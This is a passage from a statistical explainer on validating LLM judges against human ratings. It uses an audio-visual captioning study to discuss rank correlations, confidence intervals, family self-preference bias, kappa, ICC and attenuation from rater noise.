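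People also tend to disagree more when they have to judge a recording for themselves. In *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), people compared captions using the same text references as a GPT-4.1 judge. They agreed with one another on 93% of pairs for sound and 90% for video, and the judge agreed with them on 89% for sound and 87% for video. Agreement among the speaking-style listeners was much lower, at 67.3%. The tasks and captions were different, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of listening, but a written reference does leave less to disagree about.

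Chandra and colleagues kept the pairs on which their listeners disagreed. Removing difficult pairs can raise agreement. In *BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three annotators chose the caption that better fitted a recording. Fleiss' κ, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.38 for AudioCaps and 0.44 for Clotho. It rose to 0.98 and 0.84 after the researchers dropped the pairs without a clear preference. The remaining pairs give scorers a clearer standard to match, but they cover only the easier cases, which were 54% of the AudioCaps pairs and 63% of the Clotho pairs.

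#### Raters who could hear but not see

The part of the original that people can perceive also matters. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied audio descriptions, which tell blind and low-vision people what a video shows. A text-only judge compared machine-written descriptions with professional ones. Its scores correlated modestly with those of eight sighted raters who watched 42 videos (ρ = 0.453 for clarity and 0.328 for descriptiveness).

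The researchers also asked seven blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of four videos each. The text-only judge's accuracy scores correlated with theirs at −0.264. When a judge received the video and a transcript instead of the professional description, the correlation was +0.244. Venugopalan and colleagues attribute the negative correlation partly to the professional description, because the text-only judge penalises correct details that the description leaves out.

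That explanation is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence for it. With 28 ratings, neither correlation differs significantly from zero. As the researchers point out, the participants also couldn't see the picture, so they had to judge accuracy by whether a description sounded plausible and consistent. Sighted raters could have checked accuracy directly, but the paper doesn't report a correlation between their accuracy ratings and either judge's.

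#### One recording described in two ways

A study of speech translation shows how much can depend on the text that the judge reads. Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *STEB*, tested whether a translated voice keeps the emotion, speaking style and nonverbal sounds of the original, such as laughter. At least three annotators scored each pair of recordings, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the annotators were reasonably consistent. They tried three kinds of judge. One read short summaries of each recording's emotion and style, or a transcript with nonverbal sounds marked. Another read the full captions from which a language model had made the summaries, and a third listened to the recordings directly. These are the Spearman correlations with the human scores:

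| Comparison | Emotion | Style | Nonverbal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 0.584 | 0.514 | 0.789 |
| Judge reading summaries or marked transcripts | 0.515 | 0.427 | 0.518 |
| Judge reading full captions | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.193 |
| Judge listening to the audio | 0.044 | 0.158 | −0.009 |

For emotion, the correlation rose from almost zero to nearly the level between annotators when the judge read summaries instead of full captions, even though the summaries added no information about the recording. The full captions apparently contained the relevant information, but the judge used it poorly until another model extracted it. The p-values imply that only about 60 pairs remained for emotion, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. The judge that listened directly did no better than the one that read full captions.

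## What a rank correlation of 0.8 says and what it leaves open

An increase from 0.047 to 0.515 is clearly an improvement, but a single coefficient is harder to interpret. The April 2026 judge has a Spearman's ρ of 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for vision. Someone who wants to adopt it needs to know how often it will prefer the better of two captions and whether to take its average scores at face value. Spearman's ρ is quite informative about preferences between captions but gives almost no information about the averages, and the study's main claims are about averages.

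### From ρ to pairs of captions

A coefficient becomes easier to interpret if we assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves and that their relationship is a straight line with random scatter around it. Statisticians call such scores bivariate normal. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) lists the standard results for this case. In a large sample, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both depend only on the ordinary correlation $r$:

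$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

Solving the first equation gives $r = 2\sin(\pi\rho/6)$. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that the two scorers put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The share in the same order is therefore $(1+\tau)/2$, or

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For sound, a ρ of 0.816 gives an $r$ of about 0.829, and the judge and the raters put about 81% of caption pairs in the same order. For vision, a ρ of 0.732 gives an $r$ of about 0.748, and they agree on about 77% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 captions, so the judge would order roughly 3,800 of them differently from the raters for sound and 4,600 for vision.

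The real scores may not follow bell curves. Factual and counterfactual captions had very different average sound scores, so the distribution may well have two humps. Without assuming bell curves, a ρ of 0.816 only guarantees that the share is between about 70% and 94%. The speaking-style study allows a rough check of the conversion because it reported both coefficients for its 14 systems. Its ρ of 0.895 converts to 86% of pairs, and the true share was 89%.

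The 81% also averages over easy and hard pairs. Under the same assumptions, if people's scores for two captions are $d$ standard deviations apart, the probability that the judge orders them the same way is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two coefficients this gives:

| Gap between the human scores, in standard deviations | Sound | Vision |
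|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 65% |
| 1 | 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 94% |

Developers can rely on this judge most of the time to discard captions that describe the wrong soundtrack. A single verdict is much less useful for picking the better of two decent captions, so developers would need to average its verdicts over many clips.

### How precise the two coefficients are

A different set of 200 captions would have given somewhat different coefficients. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes the standard way to calculate a confidence interval, which uses the Fisher transformation. The method converts the coefficient from the scale of −1 to 1 to an unlimited scale, adds and subtracts a margin there, and converts the results back. This matters for high correlations because a coefficient of 0.816 can fall further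 than it can rise. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) also recommends the transformation when the true value is close to −1 or 1.

The formula given earlier for 14 systems is Bonett and Wright's version for Spearman's ρ, and it works for captions too. For sound, $\operatorname{artanh}(0.816)$ is 1.145. The standard error on the stretched scale is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.816^2/2}{200-3}} \approx 0.082$$

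and 1.96 times that is 0.161. The interval on the stretched scale runs from 0.984 to 1.306, which converts back to 0.75 and 0.86. The same steps for vision give 0.65 to 0.80. Expressed as pairs in the same order, the intervals are about 78 to 84% for sound and 73 to 80% for vision.

So the judge may not be better at sound than at vision. If we treat the two coefficients as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because both coefficients come from the same captions and the same two students.

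The formula also assumes normal scores. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics* notes that automatic and human scores generally aren't normal, though the formula can still work well in practice. Tiwari used the bootstrap, which doesn't need that assumption. It draws new samples from the existing items thousands of times and recalculates the coefficient each time. For Qwen2.5-7B, with a ρ of 0.303 over 300 answers, the bootstrap interval was 0.194 to 0.405, and the formula gives the same interval to three decimal places.

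Dependence between items is a more serious problem, and an ordinary bootstrap over items doesn't account for it. Some videos in the April 2026 data appear once with their own sound and once with a replacement, and two captions of the same video may share a difficulty, such as a vague visual reference. In the worst case, the 200 captions would be only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the intervals would widen to 0.72–0.88 for sound and 0.61–0.82 for vision. These intervals account for the choice of captions but not the choice of raters.

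Selvakumar and colleagues don't report a p-value, but one would add little, because nobody expected a capable language model to score at random when given, for example, a caption about barking and a reference about typing. The usual p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the judge's scores had no relation to people's. For a coefficient of 0.816 and 200 independent captions, it is below $10^{-40}$.

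With 200 captions, a ρ of 0.14 is significant at the 5% level, although a judge with that correlation orders only about 55% of pairs correctly. The weaker of Tiwari's two judges had a ρ of 0.258 (p < 0.0001), but its score for a typical answer was 28 points out of 100 away from the human average.

### A perfect correlation with the wrong averages

Suppose people give a caption the score $h$, and a judge gives it $0.5 + 0.5h$. The judge puts every pair of captions in the same order as people do, so ρ is exactly 1. But it never scores below 0.5, and it halves every difference. If people's average fell from 0.60 on factual videos to 0.23 on counterfactual ones, a drop of 62%, the judge's average would fall from 0.80 to 0.615, a drop of 23%.

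A stricter judge can instead exaggerate the relative drop. If it scored every caption 0.1 lower than people did, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.13. The difference would still be 37 points, but the relative drop would grow to 74%. ρ would again be 1, as long as no score reached the bottom of the scale.

When the spacing of the scores is uneven, even the order of two averages can change. Suppose a judge squares the human score, which also leaves ρ at 1 (the numbers are invented):

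| System | Human scores for two captions | Human average | Judge's scores | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.2025 and 0.3025 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.01 and 0.64 | 0.33 |

People and the judge rank all four captions in the same order, but on average people prefer system A and the judge prefers system B. Squaring shrinks low and middling scores more than high ones, so it favours a system that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad.

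A reversal of this kind is unlikely to explain the main result of April 2026. If counterfactual captions are worse than factual ones throughout the range, any judge that ranks captions in the same order as people will give the counterfactual ones a lower average. The direction of the fall from 60% to 23% is therefore fairly reliable, but its size depends on how the judge uses the scale, which ρ does not measure.

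The experiments that blocked parts of the network are more vulnerable to errors in the judge's scale, because Selvakumar and colleagues report their results as relative changes. A percentage change only makes sense if a score of zero means that the caption got nothing right. If the average human rating rose from 0.23 to 0.345, that would be a 50% improvement. The judge that scores $0.5 + 0.5h$ would go from 0.615 to about 0.67, an improvement of 9%. A judge that was too harsh would show a 50% improvement when human ratings had improved by less.

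The students were introduced to the same rubric as the judge, which is some reason to expect them to use the scale similarly. But the study doesn't report the students' average scores. Averaging their 200 sound scores for factual captions and their 200 for counterfactual ones would show whether their scores also fell by about 37 points.

A judge's scores can be far too high or too low overall. Tiwari's two judges scored answers 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both judges were old, small models, so these figures don't show how generous a current judge would be. But Tiwari reports the average error alongside the correlation, so readers can see the problem.

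### Scores for words that nobody rated

The same judge also scored the words decoded from Qwen2.5-Omni's internal representations, which got 61.4%, compared with 23% for the captions. The two students rated only captions, so the correlation of 0.816 is no evidence that the 61.4% is accurate.

A list of decoded words is quite unlike a caption because it has no grammar and sometimes mixes two languages. A judge might credit "engine" too readily because it appears in a long list, or miss a word that a person would accept. People would have to score some of the lists to check for these errors.

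The score for decoded words also measures recall, but without the caption prompt's penalty for invented sounds. The four in-context examples for sound give an idea of how much that penalty can matter. Their captions name one of three real sounds, one of two, and the only real sound in each of the last two cases. Their average recall is therefore about 0.71, while their average fidelity score is 0.56.

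The same four captions differ by about 15 points depending on the measure. They illustrate particular mistakes and are not a sample of ordinary captions, so the typical difference could be smaller or larger. A difference of 15 points would account for less than half of the 38-point gap for Qwen2.5-Omni but more than half of the 26-point gap for VideoLLaMA 2.1. Recall also has a floor above zero, because common words such as "man" and "speaking" will match some references by chance. Scoring each list against the reference for an unrelated clip would measure that floor.

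Other studies show that a judge's correlation with people may not hold on new material. Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge used the same rubric throughout to score answers written by a single model, yet its ordinary correlation with people was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics.

A stronger model can fail in the same way when the material changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Cohen's kappa between the model and human annotators was 0.78 for ordinary concepts but only 0.24 for concepts the researchers had altered. Captions from a network with blocked connections are also altered, so a judge's agreement with human raters could drop on them too.

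### A bonus for the judge's own family

A judge may also score some systems too generously and others not, for example by favouring its own family, which for Qwen3-32B includes Qwen2.5-Omni.

It isn't enough to show that a judge gives its own family high scores, because the family's answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations with human scores. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models judged the 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three people also rated each answer. Leaving out a term for the quality being judged, the regression was

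$$\text{judge's score} = a + b\,h + g\cdot\text{own} + f\cdot\text{family} + \text{error}$$

Here $h$ is the average human score, "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. $a$ measures how generous the judge is to everyone, and $b$ measures how strongly its scores follow people's. $g$ and $f$ are the bonuses the judge gives its own answers and those of related models, compared with other answers that people rated equally highly.

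GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The study included no Qwen judge, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3-32B would favour Qwen2.5-Omni.

The estimates depend on the human scores being good enough. If GPT-4o's answers were better in some way that its own scores reflected but the human scores missed, the regression would count the difference as favouritism. This is a real possibility, because the raters agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's α averaged 0.28). When Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis using scores from judges of other families instead of human scores, the pattern stayed much the same.

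A judge may give a bonus to captions from its own model family without any effect on ρ. If one model wrote all the captions in a validation sample, the bonus raises every score equally and doesn't change the ranks. This could have happened in April 2026, since Selvakumar and colleagues don't say which model wrote the 200 captions.

Even when the captions come from several models, the correlation can miss a judge's bias toward its own model family. For example, the judge might add 0.10 to the scores of captions from its own family, which make up half of the set. If people rate the two halves equally and the judge's scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.3, an ordinary correlation of 0.816 would fall to about 0.805. That drop is far too small to notice with 200 captions, but a bonus of 0.10 could easily put the wrong system first.

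Much smaller bonuses can matter when systems have similar scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02 on a scale up to 1, which is comparable to the bonuses they measured. On counterfactual videos, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o2.6 differed by only 0.009 in sound fidelity, so a bonus of that size could decide which ranks higher.

### Whether 0.8 is high

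*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) follows a convention that calls correlations of 0.60 to 0.79 strong and those of 0.80 or more very strong. The intervals for both April 2026 coefficients reach the 0.80 boundary, so these labels are more precise than the data can support. More importantly, the same value may be easy to reach on one task and impressive on another.

In the healthcare review, 13 studies reported a correlation between an LLM judge and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. One of the highest, 0.92, came from a structured assessment of clinical skills, while GPT-4o reached only 0.48 when scoring counselling responses on several subjective aspects of safety. The 0.816 for sound would be in the upper part of this range and the 0.732 for vision near the middle. This comparison is loose because ten of the 13 correlations are Pearson coefficients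 and the tasks have little in common with captioning.

Han and colleagues had 54 language models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three experts scored the same answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. To go beyond the first test, a model needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 between its scores and the experts' average, and 36 models met this requirement.

The second test compared each judge's average kappa with the experts to the human level, which is the average kappa between pairs of experts and was 0.801. A judge reached the top tier if it was no more than one standard deviation below the human level, and 27 judges did. The nine that failed weren't poor judges, as their kappas were still 0.71 to 0.75. Mixtral-8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753, because the test recalculates the human level for each judge and takes its standard deviation from just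 three pairs of experts.

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough to evaluate a judge. They support this with a sound argument, using the example of an imaginary judge that always scores 0.3 lower than people and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Their results are weaker support. The nine judges that passed the correlation threshold but failed on kappa had correlations of 0.800 to 0.823, while the 27 in the top tier had correlations of 0.826 to 0.880. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges. Kappa therefore worked here as a stricter version of the same test, and didn't identify any judge that had an excellent correlation but scored consistently too high or too low.

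### Measures that use the scores themselves

Several measures do respond to level and spacing, and the simplest are two averages. If $J_i$ is the judge's score on caption $i$ and $H_i$ is the human average, the signed error is the mean of $J_i - H_i$, which shows whether the judge is too generous overall. The mean absolute error is the mean of $|J_i - H_i|$, which shows how far off a typical score is, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

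Cohen's kappa suits categories. It compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score a lot. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge and experts agreed on 80% of items but had a kappa of only 0.59. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51% of the items, probably because one category was very common.

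Ordinary kappa treats a near miss like a complete miss, which is wasteful when the categories have an order. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, usually the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (J_i-H_i)^2 \text{ over the items}}{\text{mean of } (J_i-H_k)^2 \text{ over all pairings of scores}}$$

The denominator is the squared difference we would expect if the human scores were shuffled at random. Researchers normally sort fidelity scores into a few bands before using this measure.

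The intraclass correlation, or ICC, needs no bands. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to Pearson's coefficient because it measures absolute agreement. For one judge, one human average and many items, the version they use comes close to

$$\text{ICC} \approx \frac{2\,r\,s_J s_H}{s_J^2+s_H^2+(\bar J-\bar H)^2}$$

where $s_J$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and $\bar J$ and $\bar H$ their means. It equals 1 only if the scores are identical. A low correlation reduces it, and so does a difference in spread or in level. With squared weights, weighted kappa gives nearly the same value on the same scores.

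Here are these measures for three invented judges. Human scores average 0.415, halfway between 0.60 and 0.23, and have a standard deviation of 0.3. The random errors have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the calculation ignores the ends of the scale.

| Judge's score | ρ | Signed error | Absolute error | ICC | A fall from 0.60 to 0.23 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 + 0.5h$ | 1 | +0.29 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.80 to 0.615 |
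| $h - 0.1$ | 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.13 |
| $h$ plus random error | 0.81 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.23 |

The judge with random errors has the lowest ρ, about the same as the sound judge of April 2026, but it is the only one that gets both averages right. It would be the best choice for comparing averages, though either of the others would be better for ranking single captions.

A smaller absolute error can also come with a lower ICC. Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score 25 items from each of six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. On sentence similarity, the average of the models was off by 10% of the scale, and the ICC was 0.905. On answers to open-ended questions, the error was only 8.5%, but the ICC fell to 0.517. This is probably because the open-ended answers received similar scores, so a small error was enough to obscure the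 differences between them.

Tiwari's results show the same effect with an ordinary correlation. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.678 and an absolute error of 19.5 points on factual questions. On instruction following, the correlation was only 0.154, but the error was smaller, at 16.4 points.

Li, Zhao and colleagues mainly asked whether the range of the scoring scale matters. Students and models scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on all three, so the scales differed only in range. Across all items, the ICC between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840, respectively. The absolute error was 11 to 12% of the scale in each case. The 0–5 scale therefore had a modest advantage, but not on every benchmark. On sentence similarity, the benchmark most like comparing a caption with a reference, agreement was highest on the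 0–100 scale (0.928).

One of the six models was Qwen3-32B, the judge used in April 2026. On its own, it had an ICC of 0.68 to 0.73 with the students' average and an absolute error of 15 to 16% of the scale. On a fidelity scale from 0 to 1, that would be a typical error of about 0.15. The captioning judge may well do better, because it had a reference caption and four worked examples, and it reasoned before scoring. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the model without its reasoning mode. Errors of 0.15 would matter little in an average over 250 captions unless they were consistently in one direction, for example if the judge scored counterfactual captions too harshly.

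## How the choice of items and the noise in human ratings move the coefficient

An error of a given size can go with a high correlation or a low one, depending on how much the captions differ in quality. One of the invented judges above reproduced the human scores with random errors whose standard deviation was 0.21. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, that judge's ordinary correlation with them is 0.82. On a more uniform set of captions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation would be 0.43, although the judge would be exactly as accurate as before. With $s$ for the spread of the human scores and $e$ for the spread of the errors,

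$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Noise in the human ratings also lowers the coefficient, because a judge can't agree closely with scores that are partly noise. Selvakumar and colleagues don't report the spread of the scores or the agreement between the two students, so we can only try out plausible values.

### An easy half and a hard half

Of the 200 captions in the April 2026 human study, 100 describe factual videos and 100 describe counterfactual ones, so 10,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs contain one of each. Most of these mixed pairs are easy to rank on sound, because a caption that describes the wrong soundtrack usually deserves the lower score.

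Suppose that the judge's scores and the human scores both average 0.60 on factual captions and 0.23 on counterfactual ones, the averages reported for Qwen2.5-Omni. Suppose also that both have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each half, and that they correlate at 0.65 there. (The spread and the 0.65 are assumptions, because the study gives no figures for the separate halves.) Write $r_w$ for the correlation within the halves, $s$ for the standard deviation there and $d$ for the difference between the two averages. The correlation across all the captions is then

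$$r = \frac{r_w s^2 + d^2/4}{s^2 + d^2/4} = \frac{0.65\times 0.04 + 0.034}{0.04+0.034} \approx 0.81$$

The gap between the halves adds the same amount to the fraction's numerator and denominator, which pulls the result towards 1. If scores are normally distributed within each half, the judge and the raters would rank about 89% of pairs with one item from each half the same way, but only 73% of pairs from the same half. Across all pairs, agreement would be 81%, the share that a ρ of 0.816 implied earlier.

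The size of the boost depends heavily on the assumed spread. Treating 0.816 as an ordinary correlation, these are the values of $r_w$ that would produce it:

| Standard deviation within each half | Correlation within each half |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 |

The first row is unlikely, because the printed sound scores run from 0.0 to 1.0. Pooling probably accounts for some of the coefficient for sound, but not most of it.

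It should have done much less for vision. Replacing the soundtrack leaves the picture unchanged, and Selvakumar and colleagues found that blocking the sound did not worsen descriptions of the picture in counterfactual videos. The two halves therefore probably have similar vision scores, and the coefficient of 0.732 may be close to the correlation within each half. In the example above, the judge would then order captions of the same kind better on vision (0.73) than on sound (0.65), even though the published coefficient is higher for sound.

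Pooling is reasonable because the 200 captions have the same mix as the full set of 500 videos, and because the study's main comparison is between the two halves, so a judge that can tell the halves apart is useful. But the experiments that block parts of the network stay within one half, so the pooled figure for sound is probably too high for them.

### Coefficients that change when the sample is split

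Other studies do report the coefficients for separate groups. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) tested judges on deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For instance, an entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* does not match an entry for the whole film series. The two researchers scored 102 pairs of entries themselves, 50 matching and 52 not, and compared their average scores with those of three judges.

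| Pairs of entries | Spearman's ρ between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| All 102 | 0.860 to 0.920 |
| 50 matching | 0.228 to 0.412 |
| 52 non-matching | 0.779 to 0.867 |

(The figures for the separate groups come from prompts that showed the judge the decision it was checking.)

Coefficients of around 0.9 are easier to reach than they look when a sample contains two very different groups. Suppose that the judge and the raters both rank every item in one half above every item in the other. Even if their rankings within the halves have nothing to do with each other, ρ will be about 0.75. With $\rho_w$ for the average coefficient within the halves, and no ties, the result for a large sample is

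$$\rho = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14\,\rho_w$$

Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.8 within the two groups give an overall ρ of about 0.89, in the middle of the reported range. The groups in the study were not perfectly separate, since the annotators did not give low scores to 17% of the non-matching pairs, but the average score was 9.8 out of 10 for matching pairs and 1.9 for non-matching pairs.

The judges may have been going along with the displayed decision, which would explain the low figures. Ravideshik and Kejriwal say the pattern is compatible with this but doesn't establish it. The judges had given all the matching pairs high scores, and so little variation lowers a rank correlation by itself. The groups are also small, and a ρ of 0.228 over 50 pairs is not significantly different from zero.

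A study of an audio judge shows the same effect on human agreement. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people listen to 209 recordings of customer-service calls and rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers had deliberately damaged 57 of the recordings, for example by adding noise or stretches of silence. These are the average correlations for the clarity of the audio:

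| Comparison | All 209 recordings | 152 undamaged recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Judge with one person | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the higher figures reflect a shared sensitivity to the damage. On ordinary calls, people hardly agreed on which of two recordings was clearer. The judge was still within one point of the average human rating on 92.8% of those calls, because almost all sounded fine and people rated them 4.59 on average. The first column is useful for detecting broken audio, and the second for choosing between two working systems.

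Pooling can also lower a coefficient. For the overall fidelity of the same recordings, the correlation between people was 0.20 on undamaged calls and 0.11 on the full set. The term $d^2/4$ in the formula above applies when both scorers have the same gap between the groups. If their gaps are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the term becomes $d_1 d_2/4$, which lowers the correlation when the gaps have opposite signs.

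Choosing items that cover a wide range of scores can raise the correlation between human and judge ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 of 2,500 model responses, chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. For a trait called guardedness, human and judge scores correlated at 0.78 when both covered those 300 responses, and at 0.63 when the judge's scores covered all 2,500. The paper warns that this selection raises the first correlation. The second would be lower anyway because the human and judge scores cover partly different responses, so the gap of 0.15 overstates the effect of the selection.

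### When most items deserve similar scores

Researchers often attribute a low coefficient to a narrow range of scores. This is sometimes right, but it needs checking against the scores.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, altered the internal activations of language models to make them explain things by analogy, and had Qwen2.5-72B rate the analogies from 1 to 5. To check this judge, 15 people rated 90 explanations from three models. A third of the explanations came from models prompted to use an analogy, a third came from models with altered activations, and a third were plain. The overall ρ between the judge's ratings and the human ratings was 0.663, and it ranged from 0.502 to 0.807 across the three models. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest value, which Xu attributes to smaller differences among that model's outputs.

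The judge's average scores on a larger set of 300 concepts allow a check:

| Model | ρ with people | Plain explanations | Prompted for an analogy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.807 | 2.66 | 4.24 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.604 | 2.74 | 4.38 | 1.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.502 | 2.79 | 3.58 | 0.79 |

Llama's outputs differed about half as much as the other models', as Xu suggests. But Gemma's outputs differed as much as Qwen's, and Gemma's ρ was still far lower. With 30 explanations per model, chance could account for much of the difference in ρ.

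The overall ρ of 0.663 is weak evidence that the judge can tell a good analogy from a mediocre one, because a judge that only noticed whether there was an analogy at all could reach about the same figure. Raters gave the plain explanations an average of 1.32 and those from prompted models 3.80. If a judge and the raters both ranked the 30 plain explanations below the other 60, and their rankings were otherwise unrelated, ρ would be about 0.67.

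Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, also put a low coefficient down to a narrow range. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 managers rate a model's recommendations for ten business decisions on four qualities:

| Quality | ρ | Judge's average (1–5) | Managers' average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the justification | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
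| Adherence to constraints | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

The coefficient for actionability was not significant (ρ = 0.530, p = 0.115), and Ozturk Birim and colleagues say that near-ceiling scores left little variance to rank. Yet the managers' average was even closer to the ceiling for adherence to constraints, where ρ was 0.898. The judge's average of 4.10 also left room for higher scores. A narrow range may still be the reason, but standard deviations would be better evidence of that than averages. Ten decisions are too few for a firm explanation, because the coefficient for actionability is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to almost 0.9.

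### The limit set by two raters

Even a perfect judge will not correlate perfectly with human scores that contain random error. Suppose each person's score is the value that a very large panel would settle on, plus an error of that person's own. The reliability of the scores is then the share of their variance that comes from real differences between captions. Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, worked out the consequence for correlations in 1904. If $R_J$ and $R_H$ are the reliabilities of the judge's scores and the human scores,

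$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J\,R_H}$$

Statisticians call this effect attenuation and correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. For a judge, it usually makes sense to correct only for noise in the human ratings, because random variation in the judge's scores will also be present when developers use it and is therefore part of its performance. The highest expected correlation for a judge is then $\sqrt{R_H}$.

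Averaging several raters reduces the error. If single raters correlate with one another at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

*SCRIBE* (2026) sets out both steps for human judgements of meaning. It checked the resulting limits by correlating the average ratings from two separate groups of four raters, and the two methods agreed to within 0.005.

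The formulas give the following limits for the two students of April 2026. The last two columns show the published coefficients after correction, assuming the researchers averaged the students' scores. The formulas apply to ordinary correlations, so the results are approximate for Spearman's ρ.

| Correlation between the students | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation | Sound (0.816), corrected | Vision (0.732), corrected |
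|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The judge's correlation of 0.816 for sound does not show on its own whether a better judge is possible. If the students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.5, that result would already be as high as the noise in their ratings allows, and raising it would require better human scores. If they correlated at 0.9, there would be clear room for a better judge.

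The limits would also be lower if the researchers correlated the judge with each student separately and averaged the two results. The limit for a single rater is $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.71 when the two students' ratings correlate at 0.5. A coefficient of 0.816 would then imply that the students' ratings correlated at about 0.67 or more.

#### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the judge's. This is probably false for text-only raters, because a faulty reference caption can mislead them and the judge in the same way. The calculation treats such shared mistakes as part of the true score, so a corrected correlation of 0.90 would only mean that the judge agrees closely with a large panel of text-only raters.

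Underestimating reliability also makes the corrected figure too high. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem with short questionnaires, and it capped corrected values at 1 because they can exceed that. If the two students' ratings had correlated at 0.45, the corrected figure for sound would be 1.04, which could come from chance or from errors that the judge shares with the students.

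The limit that rating noise places on the coefficient can be very uncertain. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares LLM judges with workers' ratings, the average ratings for whole occupations had an estimated reliability of only 0.093, which limits a judge's expected coefficient to about 0.30. The paper presents this limit as context that depends on assumptions, not as a universal ceiling. Given the reported uncertainty in the reliability, the limit could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. For broader job families, the same body of ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.731, which implies a limit of about 0.85.

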